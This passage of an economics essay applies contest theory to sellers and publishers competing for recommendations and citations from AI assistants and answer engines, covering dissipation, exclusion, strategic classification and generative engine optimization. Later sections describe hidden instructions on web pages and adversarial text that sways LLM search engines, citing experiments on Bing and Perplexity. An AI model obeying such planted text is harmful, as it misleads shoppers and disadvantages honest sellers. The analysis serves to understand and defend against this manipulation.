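No seller in this model spends more than the prize is worth. A seller can do so in a *war of attrition*, where rivals keep spending until all but one give up. Two sellers who watch each other's pages and respond every week are closer to a war of attrition than to a contest in which each makes a single sealed choice. The winner only has to match what its last rival spent before quitting. Hillman and Samet note that the total spending of equal contestants again equals the value of the prize on average.

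Laboratory results match the equilibrium's pattern of spending better than its average. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, an experiment on contests where the highest spender wins, found that participants often spent very little or a great deal, but spent more on average than the equilibrium predicts. When the prize was worth the same to everyone, they often spent more than its expected value if they won. The 100% ceiling on average spending therefore depends on contestants calculating well.

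### Unequal sellers

Now suppose the recommendation is worth v₁ to one seller and v₂ to the other, with v₁ at least as large as v₂. The stronger seller may earn more on each kettle, or each dollar it spends may do more to win the recommendation. Baye and colleagues point out that a contestant whose effort costs half as much behaves like one that values the prize twice as much.

The weaker seller will never spend more than v₂, so the stronger one can win for certain by spending v₂, or a cent more. That guarantees it a profit of v₁ − v₂, and in equilibrium it earns exactly this on average, while the weaker seller earns nothing. These two profits determine how each seller must behave:

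- For the weaker seller to earn nothing at every amount it might spend, the stronger one's spending must be uniform between 0 and v₂. Its mean is v₂/2.
- For the stronger seller to earn v₁ − v₂ at every amount, the weaker one must stay out with probability 1 − v₂/v₁, and otherwise spend a uniform amount between 0 and v₂. Its mean is (v₂/v₁) × v₂/2.

Expected total spending is therefore

(v₂/2) × (1 + v₂/v₁)

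When the weaker seller does compete, it has an even chance, so it wins with probability v₂/(2v₁). In a Tullock contest with r = 1, total spending is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) and the weaker seller wins with probability v₂/(v₁ + v₂). With v₁ = $100:

| v₂ | Rule | Total spending | Weaker seller wins | Stronger seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Highest effort wins | $37.50 | 25% | $50 |
| $50 | Tullock, r = 1 | $33.33 | 33% | $44.44 |
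| $20 | Highest effort wins | $12 | 10% | $80 |
| $20 | Tullock, r = 1 | $16.67 | 17% | $69.44 |

The winner-take-all ranker draws more spending than the noisy ranker when the weaker seller's prize is $50, but less when it is $20. The two totals are equal when (1 + v₂/v₁)² = 2, or v₂/v₁ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Fang (2002) derived this condition in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*. Below that ratio, the winner-take-all ranker wastes less if all the effort is manipulation. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, explain this by the effect of the gap between the prizes on rivalry. A weak seller that is likely to be outspent has little reason to enter an all-pay auction, so the stronger seller can spend less too. Under a noisy ranker, a few dollars still buy some chance of winning, so both keep spending.

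The weaker seller wins less often under the winner-take-all rule at every ratio below 1. This helps shoppers only if the seller with more to gain also has the better kettle. If that seller has more to gain because its kettles are cheap to make and overpriced, a ranker that favours it more strongly will mislead shoppers more often.

When sellers value the prize differently, some less sensitive ranker draws more spending than the sharpest one. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, prove that whenever two contestants value the prize differently, some Tullock contest with r below 2 draws more spending than the all-pay auction. If the prize is worth $100 to one seller and $50 to the other, a contest with r = 1.38 draws about $41.50 in total, compared with an average of $37.50 in the all-pay auction. At that sensitivity, the weaker seller barely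 breaks even but still competes every time.

Real assistants are seldom perfectly consistent, so the all-pay results would be of limited use if a little noise overturned them. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) shows that they partly survive, since a two-seller Tullock contest with r of 2 or more has an equilibrium with the same expected spending as the all-pay auction. Other equilibria may exist, because nobody had found the complete set when Mealem and Nitzan wrote.

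With more than two sellers, small differences in what the recommendation is worth to them can leave only two competing. Suppose it is worth $100, $50 and $40 to three sellers. If the third spends $20, it outspends the first with probability 20/50, so even if the second spent nothing, the third would expect to win only $16. It would also lose money on average if it spent any other amount, so it stays out, and the first two behave as if it did not exist. *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) uses this to explain why few people take part in contests for political favours and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth. This is one answer to Tullock's puzzle about why he saw so little rent seeking.

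### Removing or handicapping the strongest seller

Removing a strong seller who discourages the others can raise total spending. Suppose the recommendation is worth $100 to one seller and $50 to each of two others. Together they spend at most $37.50 on average. Without the strong seller, the other two compete as equals, and their average total spending rises to $50. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) discovered this *exclusion principle* in *Rigging the lobbying process*. A politician who wants the largest total of campaign contributions may do best to shut out the lobbyist who values the favour most.

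Excluding the strongest seller raises total spending only if the remaining sellers are well matched. If the three sellers' prizes are $100, $50 and $45, exclusion raises total spending from $37.50 to $42.75. If the third prize is $40 instead, total spending falls slightly, to $36. Fang shows that the exclusion principle does not apply to the Tullock contest with r = 1. In that contest, sellers with prizes of $100, $50 and $50 spend $40 in total, and excluding the strongest reduces this to $25.

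The operator of an AI assistant usually collects none of this money, so it lacks the politician's motive, but it could produce the same effect by accident. For instance, a separate leaderboard for open-weight models leaves out any closed model that would have dominated it. If several close rivals remain, they may spend more to reach the top than they would have on a combined leaderboard, assuming the top place is worth as much.

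Handicapping the strongest contestant can raise spending much more than excluding it. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) considers a rule under which the strongest contestant wins only if it beats every rival by a fixed margin. Suppose winning is worth $100 to the stronger of two sellers and $50 to the weaker. With a margin of $40, the stronger seller adds $40 to whatever it would have spent. Neither seller's chance of winning changes, but total spending rises from $37.50 to $77.50. As the margin approaches $50, the total approaches $87.50. Under this rule, an organizer seeking revenue never gains by excluding the strongest contestant.

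An organizer could instead make the contest even by counting each dollar from the weaker seller as two. Mealem and Nitzan report that total spending is then the average of the two prizes, or $75. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* finds that if an organizer can choose such weights to maximize effort, it gains nothing by excluding contestants, and the all-pay auction draws more spending than the r = 1 contest however unequal the contestants are. An operator that boosts small sellers out of fairness will therefore probably make both sides compete harder, because much of the saving without weights came from the weaker seller giving up.

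People may not behave as the exclusion principle assumes. Fehr and Schmid, in *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction*, tested it in the laboratory and found that excluding the strongest bidder did not raise total spending, even where the theory predicted it would. The strongest bidders settled for a much smaller but safer profit. In the kettle example, a strong seller doing this would regularly spend about $50 to make sure of winning, instead of gambling on a lower amount.

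### What private information changes

So far each seller has known what the recommendation is worth to its rivals, but real sellers seldom know each other's margins. Suppose instead that each seller knows only its own value, and that each rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Each seller then chooses a definite budget that rises with its own value. It does not need to randomize, because its rivals cannot see its value and so cannot predict its budget.

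With two such sellers, one that values the recommendation at v spends v²/200, so a seller with a value of $80 spends $32. With five, each spends 0.8 × v × (v/100)⁴, so a seller with a value of $50 spends $2.50 and one with a value of $90 spends about $47. The market again has many small budgets and a few large ones, even though no seller chose its budget at random.

Sellers also keep some profit. With two sellers, total spending averages $33.33, and the recommendation is worth an average of $66.67 to the winner. With five, those averages are $66.67 and $83.33, a dissipation rate of 80%. Equal sellers therefore dissipate the full value only if they know they are equal.

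Private information can also reverse the effect of inequality. If both sellers know that the recommendation is worth $101 to one and $100 to the other, together they spend about half a percent less than if it were worth $100 to both. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) studies two contestants whose values are private, using an equilibrium characterized in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (Amann and Leininger, 1996). If the top of one seller's range of possible values rises from $100 to $101, both sellers spend more, and their total spending rises by about half a percent. The seller with the lower range cannot be sure that its value is the lower one in a given contest, so a slightly stronger rival does not discourage it in the same way.

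Kirkegaard finds this reversal however small the uncertainty is, as long as each seller's value could fall anywhere from zero to the top of its range. The two models agree again when the gap is extreme, with the weaker seller spending almost nothing and the stronger one spending about half the prize's maximum possible value to its rival.

The case for excluding contestants also weakens. Gale and Stegeman note that when contestants draw their values independently from the same range, an organizer that wants the most spending should admit as many as possible. When some contestants are likely to be stronger than others, the organizer may gain by handicapping some, but not by excluding them.

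## What counts as waste

If five kettle sellers each spend $16 competing for a recommendation worth $100, the dissipation rate is 80%. But the loss to society could be more or less than $80, depending on what the money bought. If it paid for longer-lasting kettles, shoppers may have gained more than the sellers spent. If it went to the assistant's operator as an advertising fee, almost nothing was used up.

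### The accounts

The welfare a contest produces is

value of the selected contestant + value of improvements − resources spent − harm to bystanders

The value of the selected contestant is what the chosen kettle is worth to the shopper before any improvements, minus the cost of making and delivering it. This excludes the price, which only moves money from the shopper to the seller. It also excludes the $100 prize if every seller would earn the same from the sale, because one of them gets it whatever happens.

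An improvement has value only if it reaches someone. If there are five kettles and every shopper buys the recommended one, a safer switch on the other four helps nobody, and the cost of designing it is a loss even though the work was honest.

Resources are labour, computing and anything else that had another use. Suppose a seller pays a consultant $1,000, of which $600 covers staff time and computing and $400 is profit. The $600 is a cost to society, because the staff and machines could have done other work. The $400 is a *transfer*, money that changes hands without using up resources. The operator's spending on filters and audits is also a resource cost, like the victims' spending on protection in Tullock's theft example.

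An advertising fee is also a transfer, except for the part that pays for making and selling the advertisement. Berman and Katona (2010), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, note that the Chinese search engine Baidu sold places among its ordinary results, and so collected money that sites would otherwise have paid to optimizers. But transfers can lead people to spend resources competing for them. Posner pointed out that a bribe passes a monopoly profit to an official, but people then spend resources on becoming that official. The consultant's $400 profit similarly attracts other consultants, who spend money competing for clients.

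Bystanders are people outside the contest. Fake reviews, for example, also mislead shoppers who never use the assistant. A rival's lost sale does not count as harm to a bystander, because the winner gains that sale. If the winner's kettle is worse, the first term already includes the resulting loss.

### Too much of a good thing

Even improvement can be wasteful if sellers do too much of it. *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts* (Chung, 1996) studies a Tullock contest in which everyone's effort makes the prize bigger. Clear and accurate product pages might enlarge the prize if they led more shoppers to buy through the assistant.

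In one of his examples, scaled to dollars, the prize is 20 times the square root of total spending. The surplus is largest when sellers spend $100 in total, which creates a prize of $200 and leaves a surplus of $100. Five sellers at r = 1 spend $324 instead, which raises the prize to $360 but cuts the surplus to $36. When total spending is $100, another dollar adds a dollar to the prize and leaves the surplus unchanged, but it improves the spender's chance of winning the prize, so every seller has a reason to spend more.

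The sellers spend 90% of the prize, but the loss is 64% of the best possible surplus because the extra spending recovers part of its cost. Chung proposes measuring dissipation by the second figure when effort is productive. He also finds that an insensitive contest can draw too little effort, since each seller ignores the benefit to the others. In this example, sellers spend the right amount at r = 0.5 and too little below that.

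### Which scoring rules draw out improvement

An assistant can read a kettle's product page but cannot test the kettle over five years of use. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in 1991, for employers who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. A strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a weaker reward can be better.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can avoid this by choosing what to score. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same numbers work for a seller whose score depends on its reviews and its return rate:

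| One hour spent on | Points for reviews | Points for few returns |
|---|---|---|
| A better kettle | 2 | 2 |
| Fake reviews | 3 | 0 |
| Making returns difficult | 0 | 3 |

If the assistant looks only at reviews, the seller fakes them, because faking earns 3 points an hour and improving the kettle earns 2. If it looks only at returns, the seller obstructs them for the same reason. If it adds the two scores together, an hour spent improving the kettle earns 4 points and an hour on either trick earns 3. The seller then improves the kettle, even though this is the slower way to raise either score on its own.

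To match an hour's work on the kettle, the seller would need 40 minutes of each trick, or 80 minutes in total. Because the tricks take longer, the assistant can get the seller to improve the kettle. Suppose AI tools raise the yield of both tricks to 5 points an hour. The tricks then match the hour's work in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights will make the seller work on the kettle. A more complicated formula would not help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher feature values can induce a given mix of effort, a weighted sum can too. The assistant would need to score something else that a better kettle improves and the tricks do not.

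Their model has one person and no rivals, but it is easy to combine with a model of a contest. A seller who has decided to spend $16 will spend it in whatever way raises its score most. The contest success function therefore determines how much sellers spend, and the scoring rule determines how they divide it between improvement and manipulation. In a Tullock contest, cheaper manipulation leaves total spending unchanged but can shift it from improvement to manipulation. A regulator who tracked only optimization budgets would miss this increase in waste.

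Sellers who depend on repeat customers have another reason to make good kettles. They also rarely know exactly what a language model rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who, like these sellers, may not fully understand the evaluator or how their actions affect what it measures.

### Equal and unequal manipulation

Suppose five kettles deserve scores of 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50, and each point is worth a dollar to the shopper. Every seller spends $16 on labour and computing to add 8 points to its score. The ranking stays the same, so the whole $80 is wasted. An auditor who compared the ranking with the kettles' true quality would find nothing wrong. The best seller still can't stop, because its score would drop to 70 and it would fall behind a rival with 73.

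Now suppose the second seller is better at manipulation and gets 14 points for its $16. It wins by 79 to 78, and the shopper gets a kettle worth $5 less. The total loss is $85, made up of $80 in resources and $5 from *mis-selection*, the loss to users when someone other than the best contestant wins.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse this second kind of damage. In the version they use in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the evaluator observes

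x = η + mβγ

where η is the score a contestant would have without manipulation and γ is its gaming ability. The multiplier β is how strongly the reward depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. If all sellers have the same γ, manipulation adds the same number of points to every score and the evaluator can simply subtract it. If γ varies, a high score could mean either a good kettle or a good manipulator.

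Suppose η and γ are unrelated and vary equally among sellers. When mβ is 1, half of the variation in scores reflects quality. When mβ is 2, only a fifth does. Raising the stakes therefore makes the score less informative as well as drawing more spending. (Frankel and Kartik also show that an evaluator can improve its accuracy by relying less on a manipulable score.)

They also find that letting more observers see a contestant's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. If a second AI assistant starts reading the same product pages, sellers have more reason to manipulate them, and the first assistant may give worse recommendations even though nobody changed it.

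### Strategic classification and its social cost

Computer scientists study a related problem called *strategic classification*. In *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Another player, Contestant, knows the rule and can spend resources to change the data that Jury sees. In the paper's example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school that selected pupils by this number would give parents a reason to buy books that nobody reads. The model judges Jury's accuracy by the original data, so it treats every change as gaming, even if the child reads the books.

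An AI evaluator can offset inflated scores by setting a higher bar. Suppose an assistant wants to list every kettle that deserves a score of at least 50. A listing is worth $20 to a seller and each extra point costs $1, so sellers will pay for up to 20 extra points. If the bar is 50, sellers whose kettles deserve between 30 and 50 will pay to reach it. If the bar is 70, only kettles that deserve at least 50 will be listed, but sellers of those that deserve less than 70 will have to pay for the extra points.

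| Bar | Kettles misjudged | Average cost to deserving sellers | Average spending by all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | $0 | $2 |
| 60 | 10% | $1 | $2 |
| 70 | 0% | $4 | $2 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the cost to deserving sellers the *social burden*. It proves that an institution can become more accurate in the face of gaming only by increasing this burden, and it recommends a compromise between the two. In the example, raising the bar to 60 removes half the errors while imposing a quarter of the burden.

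Social burden can rise without any increase in waste. Average spending in the example is $2 at every bar, because a higher bar only moves the cost from undeserving sellers to deserving ones. This is unfair to the deserving sellers, but it produces a better list with the same resources. Spending would rise if many sellers deserved scores just above 50, since more of them would then have to pay.

The burden can also be unequal. If small sellers pay $2 a point, their burden at a bar of 70 is $8 instead of $4, and those who deserve less than 60 give up. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

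Any number of kettles can pass this kind of test. In a contest only one can win, so each seller has to beat its best rival's score. The sellers can therefore push up the score needed to win even if the evaluator never raises its standard.

### The case for optimization

Berman and Katona (2013) argue in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* that manipulating search rankings can help users find better sites, although search engine companies have long said that it harms users and honest sites. Their argument is about "black hat" optimization, which does nothing to improve a site, so the benefit they claim does not come from improvements to the sites.

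In their model, two sites compete for one link. A site's score is its quality, plus α times its effort e, plus a random error, and the effort costs e²/2. The search engine makes mistakes because of the error. Suppose the better site leads by 2 points, each site's error is spread evenly over a range of 10 points, and α² is 0.5. Their equations then give:

| Prize for the better site | Prize for the other site | Better site wins | Total spending |
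|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no optimization | Any, with no optimization | 68% | $0 |
| $100 | $100 | 68% | $32 |
| $100 | $50 | 80% | $12.80 |
| $50 | $100 | 46% | $28.80 |

Optimization corrects some of the search engine's mistakes when the better site gains more from visitors and so puts in more effort, but it adds to those mistakes when the worse site gains more. Berman and Katona's 2010 paper gives an example of each. Publishers of fake or unoriginal news struggled to attract advertisers, so good news sites had more to spend on optimization. In online shopping, a site selling poor goods could be very profitable if customers bought rarely and could not judge quality.

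Their measure of consumer welfare leaves out what the sites spend. In the third row of the table, the better site's chance rises by 11.5 percentage points at a cost of $12.80. That is worthwhile for society only if the better site creates at least $111 more value than the other, counting both profit and the benefit to visitors. Optimization is most likely to be worthwhile for society when visitors gain much more from a good site than the site earns from them.

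Berman and Katona make a stronger claim for search pages that also carry advertisements. If both sites can afford to advertise and visitors can search with little effort, optimization helps the better site even if it earns less per visitor. A visitor who finds a poor site at the top of the ordinary results will go on to try the advertisement, so the poor site gains nothing from the top place. A good site that wins the top place saves the advertising fee.

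But these visitors would have found the good site anyway, so they save only an extra click, while the good site uses real resources to avoid a payment that is only a transfer. The argument also requires visitors to recognise a poor result and keep looking, which a shopper can't do if an AI agent buys the first kettle it selects.

Optimization may also displace investment in quality. In Berman and Katona's 2010 paper, sites can invest first in content and then in optimization. If a point of quality costs more than a point gained through optimization, the sites invest nothing in content in the equilibrium the paper analyses.

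Another defence of spending on rankings is that it can serve as a costly signal. Spending can sort contestants perfectly when better contestants pay less for each extra point of score, a condition Frankel and Kartik cite from Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. Suppose a laboratory certificate costs the maker of a reliable kettle $40 and the maker of a faulty one $120, because the faulty kettles keep failing the tests. With a prize of $100, only the reliable maker gets certified. Society gains if avoiding the faulty kettle is worth more than $40. If both makers can get a convincing forgery for $5, the assistant can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

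### Some borderline cases

Clearer writing can be an improvement even if only the assistant reads it. For example, if a page lists a kettle's dimensions, the assistant can rule the kettle out when it won't fit under a shelf. But if the page is already clear and another rewrite only makes its phrasing suit the assistant better, that rewrite is manipulation.

Added statistics can also be useful or manipulative. A measured boiling time helps a shopper compare kettles, while adding a true but irrelevant figure that sways the assistant is manipulation. A false figure is worse, because it can also mislead people and other AI systems that read the page. Determining how much such additions change the quality of answers in AI search requires experiments.

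Hidden instructions, which shoppers cannot see but which tell an assistant to recommend a product, are pure manipulation. They cost almost nothing to add, so most of the loss comes from assistants recommending worse products and from what operators spend on defences. If the seller of the best kettle uses them to overcome an assistant's mistake, the shopper may benefit, but they are still manipulation because they do not improve the kettle.

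Sometimes the designer of a contest wants the contestants' effort. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction to make AI models safer. Developers spend money on making their models comply with a regulator's standard, and the regulator bars any model that falls short. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the more compliant one in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. In the paper's experiments, compliance rose by 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler forms of regulation.

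The tax credit is a transfer, while the developers' spending uses up resources to improve safety. Unlike the kettle sellers who lose, developers who miss the extra reward can still release their models, so their users also benefit from the safety work. Developers could still spend too much, as in Chung's contest, if further safety gains become expensive.

The proposal assumes that a developer who spends more always gets a more compliant model, and that the regulator's test data come from the same distribution as the developer's own. These assumptions rule out manipulation. If developers could raise their scores on the regulator's test without making their models safer, the auction would reward them for doing so.

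## Competition to be cited by AI search

When someone asks an *answer engine*, such as ChatGPT search or Perplexity, how to remove limescale from a kettle, it finds web pages on the subject, writes a reply and cites some of them. Publishers want to be cited, so they compete for space in that single reply. Researchers can study this competition fairly easily by rewriting one page, asking the same question again and seeing what changes.

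### How a page comes to be cited

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, divides the process into stages. The engine first decides whether to search the web. If it searches, it retrieves candidate pages, ranks them, and puts the best few into its *context*, the text that the language model reads before it answers. The model then writes the reply and attaches citations, which the reader may or may not click.

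Publishers can influence most of these stages. A page is more likely to be retrieved if it matches the wording of the question, and traditional search engine optimization helps it rank well. Once the page is in the context, its style and structure affect how much of it the model uses. But publishers see only the finished reply, not the list of candidates or their scores, so they cannot easily tell at which stage a page failed. Changes that help a page at one stage can also hurt it at another. Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve.

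The share of replies that cite a page is the rate at which the engine retrieves it multiplied by the rate at which the engine cites it once retrieved. Suppose an engine retrieves a page for 10% of the questions its publisher cares about and cites it in 40% of those cases. The page is then cited in 4% of replies to those questions. Better wording that raises the citation rate to 60% would increase this to 6%, while doubling the retrieval rate instead would increase it to 8%.

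Engines also vary in which sources they cite for the same question. Martinez describes a study by Schulte and colleagues that followed four engines for 45 days. The overlap they measured implies that two replies to the same question shared only 50% to 60% of their sources, assuming both replies cited the same number. Replies from the same day overlapped about as little as replies from different days, so most of the variation was due to chance rather than changes in the web. This is closer to the noisy ranker of a Tullock contest than to an all-pay auction. It also adds to the cost of competing, because a publisher has to ask each question many times to learn whether a change to its page had any effect.

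### The first GEO experiments

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They collected 10,000 questions and the top five Google results for each, rewrote one of the five pages using one of nine techniques, and had GPT-3.5 answer the question from the pages. Their main measure was the share of the reply's words that the model attributed to the rewritten page, with earlier words given more weight. Without rewriting, the page's share was 19.3%, close to an equal share among five pages. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old technique from traditional search, lowered it to 17.7%.

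The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the basis for the paper's well-known claim that GEO can boost visibility "by up to 40%". Martinez complains that people often present this as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment placed every page in the context from the start, so it could not test whether an engine would have found the page. It also did not measure clicks or sales. There was no strict check that the added statistics were true, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from improvement rather than manipulation.

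Later gains have been smaller. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same techniques with newer models. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 20.0% to 22.0% with one model and from 20.2% to 22.6% with another. Keyword stuffing, which had backfired in 2023, now helped a little with both. A technique that a publisher pays for may therefore lose its value when the engine changes models.

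*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from rewriting pages to attract citations. It tested rewriting techniques on more than 1,900 questions in six domains (retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates) and measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. With GPT-4o-mini as the engine, the improvement was statistically significant in only three of 54 cases, and the largest was about a third of a place. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no technique produced a significant gain. By contrast, moving a page to the top of the engine's context without changing its text raised it by 2.8 places in retail and 0.7 in news. The paper concludes that generative engine optimization (GEO) will complement traditional search optimization rather than replace it.

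They attribute the disagreement with Aggarwal's team to the choice of measure, since a page can fill more of a reply without being cited any earlier. They also say the original results generally got worse when the measure accounted for position. That is hard to reconcile with Martinez's survey, which gives the 41% gain on the position-adjusted measure.

### When rivals optimize too

All of these experiments changed one page and left its rivals alone. Puerto and colleagues also took their two most effective techniques in retail and video games and let up to ten competing pages adopt the same one. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more pages adopted the technique, and was close to zero when all of them had.

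Contest theory predicts this result for equal contestants, but it also follows from arithmetic. If one page moves up the order, another moves down, so the average change across all the pages has to be about zero. It is more useful to know whether a publisher still has a reason to optimize after its rivals have done so. The average gain can't show this, because it compares each adopter with a world in which nobody optimized, while the publisher can now only choose between optimizing and being the one page that didn't.

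Sourirajan and colleagues compared a page's share of the AI's reply with and without optimization by its rivals. For questions with five competing pages, they rewrote from zero to all four of a page's rivals, using a mixture of techniques. The table shows the page's average share across those five situations, next to its share when no rival optimized. AutoGEO and AgenticGEO are automated rewriting systems from earlier research, and the last row shows the team's own system, which reads the rival pages before choosing its techniques.

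| What the page does | Share when no rival optimizes | Predicted average share | Measured average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 18.5% | 18.0% |
| AutoGEO | 27.2% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| AgenticGEO | 28.0% | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| Competitor-aware system | 32.6% | 30.5% | 29.9% |

The predictions use the formula shared by the Tullock and softmax rules, in which a page's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The shares in the first column of figures are enough to calculate how much weight each technique adds. For rivals that used random combinations of techniques, the predictions use the weight of an all-in-one rewrite that the team also tested. The measured shares are all within a percentage point of the predictions.

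The private incentive to optimize barely shrinks when rivals optimize too. AutoGEO raises a page's share by 7.1 percentage points when its rivals do nothing, and by an average of 6.8 points across the five situations. But a page that does nothing loses share when its rivals optimize. When all four rivals optimized, a page that used only one simple technique ended up with a smaller share than if nobody had optimized, though a larger one than if it had done nothing.

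The winning system made pages worse for readers in one respect. An AI judge scored its pages 4.9 for faithfulness to the original text, compared with 8.3 for pages left alone. The team argues that this measure lowers the score for any added material, including true and useful facts, and the rewritten pages did cover more of the key points. But the measure cannot distinguish useful additions from invented ones.

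Manipulating AI search engines can leave every competitor worse off. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, set up web pages for fictitious products and added text designed to sway an engine's recommendation. They asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing listings, and varied how many of the four contained such text. Each listing did better with the text than without it, however many of its rivals used it. Yet every listing was recommended less often when all four used it than when none did. One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, often declined to recommend anything when it found several pages with text meant to influence it.

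The shares in the rewriting experiments always add up to 100%, so those experiments could not have detected a loss to publishers as a group. In this experiment, the engine could give the prize to nobody. Effort makes the prize smaller, the opposite of what happens in Chung's contest. The experiment is more than two years old and its queries specified which website to search, so its numbers may not apply to current systems.

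### Can publishers agree to hold back?

Nestaas and colleagues call their result a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice facing the two kettle sellers who each spent $30. But publishers compete repeatedly, and people who would cheat each other once may cooperate if they expect to meet again. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when that expectation is enough to sustain cooperation.

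Suppose two publishers share a market worth $100 a month. Manipulation costs $10 and succeeds half the time. If only one publisher succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, the engine's answers get so bad that users leave and the market shrinks to $40. If neither succeeds, they split the market as usual. The expected monthly profits are:

| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
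| **A refrains** | A $50, B $50 | A $25, B $65 |
| **A manipulates** | A $65, B $25 | A $32.50, B $32.50 |

In a single month, each does better by manipulating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each publisher refrains until the other manipulates, and then manipulates for ever. The first to cheat gains $15 this month and loses $17.50 in every later month. Whether that is worthwhile depends on δ, the value today of a dollar of next month's profit. Hu shows that restraint survives if

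δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

where p is the chance that manipulation succeeds, c is its cost as a fraction of the market, and β is the fraction of the market that remains when both succeed. In the example, δ must be at least 0.46. If AI tools cut the cost of manipulation from $10 to $2, the threshold rises to 0.71. Cheaper manipulation therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, even though it leaves spending unchanged in a one-off Tullock contest.

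Hu's most surprising result is that making manipulation less likely to succeed can encourage it. Let manipulation cost $5, and let δ be 0.6:

| Chance of success | Lowest δ at which restraint survives | Does it survive at δ = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.58 | Yes |
| 55% | 0.62 | No |
| 20% | 0.45 | Yes |

When manipulation nearly always works, a manipulation war between the two publishers ruins the market, so both have good reason to hold back. A filter that cuts the success rate to 55% makes cheating less profitable, but it also makes a war less destructive. In this case the second effect is larger, so the publishers no longer hold back unless the filter is improved further.

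A filter may also have no effect. If publishers can choose how aggressively to manipulate, at the same $5 cost, the most profitable success rate for a cheat in this example is about 56%, so a filter that keeps success rates below 80% would not change what anyone does. If weak attempts cost almost nothing, some publishers will make them no matter how rarely they succeed.

How easy these thresholds are to meet depends on how long a rival takes to notice the manipulation and respond, which is the length of one period in the model. If that takes a month, the thresholds should be easy to meet, since most firms value next month's dollar at well over 90 cents. Hu assumes that each publisher sees what the other did at the end of every period, but acknowledges that real publishers see only rankings, citations and traffic, which would make restraint harder. A publisher's citations may drop because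 a rival cheated or by chance, and it could take a long time to find out which if engines are as erratic as those Schulte's team measured.

Restraint is also harder with more publishers. If five publishers share the $100 and the cost stays at the original $10, the threshold rises from 0.46 to 0.74, because a publisher that cheats successfully now takes the market from four others. This calculation applies the two-publisher payoffs directly; Hu's formula for larger groups does not reduce to the two-publisher case. A thousand sites writing about limescale would also find it very hard to keep track of one another.

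### Copying the winner

Researchers have also watched publishers compete over many rounds. Raifer and colleagues ran the earliest controlled competition, using students. In such competitions, as Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) describe them in *CSP*, each student writes a document for a search query, sees how an undisclosed formula ranks it against the others, revises it and tries again. Past rankings are the only clue to the formula, so the students tended to imitate whichever document had just won. Raifer's team also showed theoretically that this strategy leads to an equilibrium. Goren and colleagues later found that imitating winners causes herding, which can reduce the amount of relevant material available to searchers.

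Mordo and colleagues replaced the students with language models, which can play hundreds of rounds. They compared seven-round games between four students with 30-round games between four copies of Meta's Llama 3.1. Like the students, the models copied winners, and their documents were more alike than the students' were. When five copies of Google's Gemma 2 competed, only about half the documents were still distinct by the end. The same five researchers have also described a platform for such games, called LEMSS.

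The most successful student in a game won 2.6 times an equal share of the rounds, while the most successful model won 1.4 times an equal share. Luck alone would put the top player at about 1.8 times an equal share over the students' seven rounds and 1.4 times over the models' 30. So some students really were better than others, but the models' results look just like a series of fair draws. Although the models revised their documents for 30 rounds, each had the same chance of winning as if none of them had changed anything. Contest theory predicts this for equal contestants, and four copies of one model are nearly equal.

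The copying had some benefits for readers. Human raters scored the models' winning documents higher than the students' for quality, but slightly lower for relevance. When the researchers told the models not to copy one another, quality and relevance both tended to fall, possibly because good material stopped spreading.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

*CHASE* asks what this rivalry does to the link between ranking well and being good. The simulation starts with pages from C-SEO Bench, covering 20 questions in each of the six domains, with five to ten pages per question. Three companies' models share the work, so that no model judges its own writing:

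- Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each question, five times in shuffled order.
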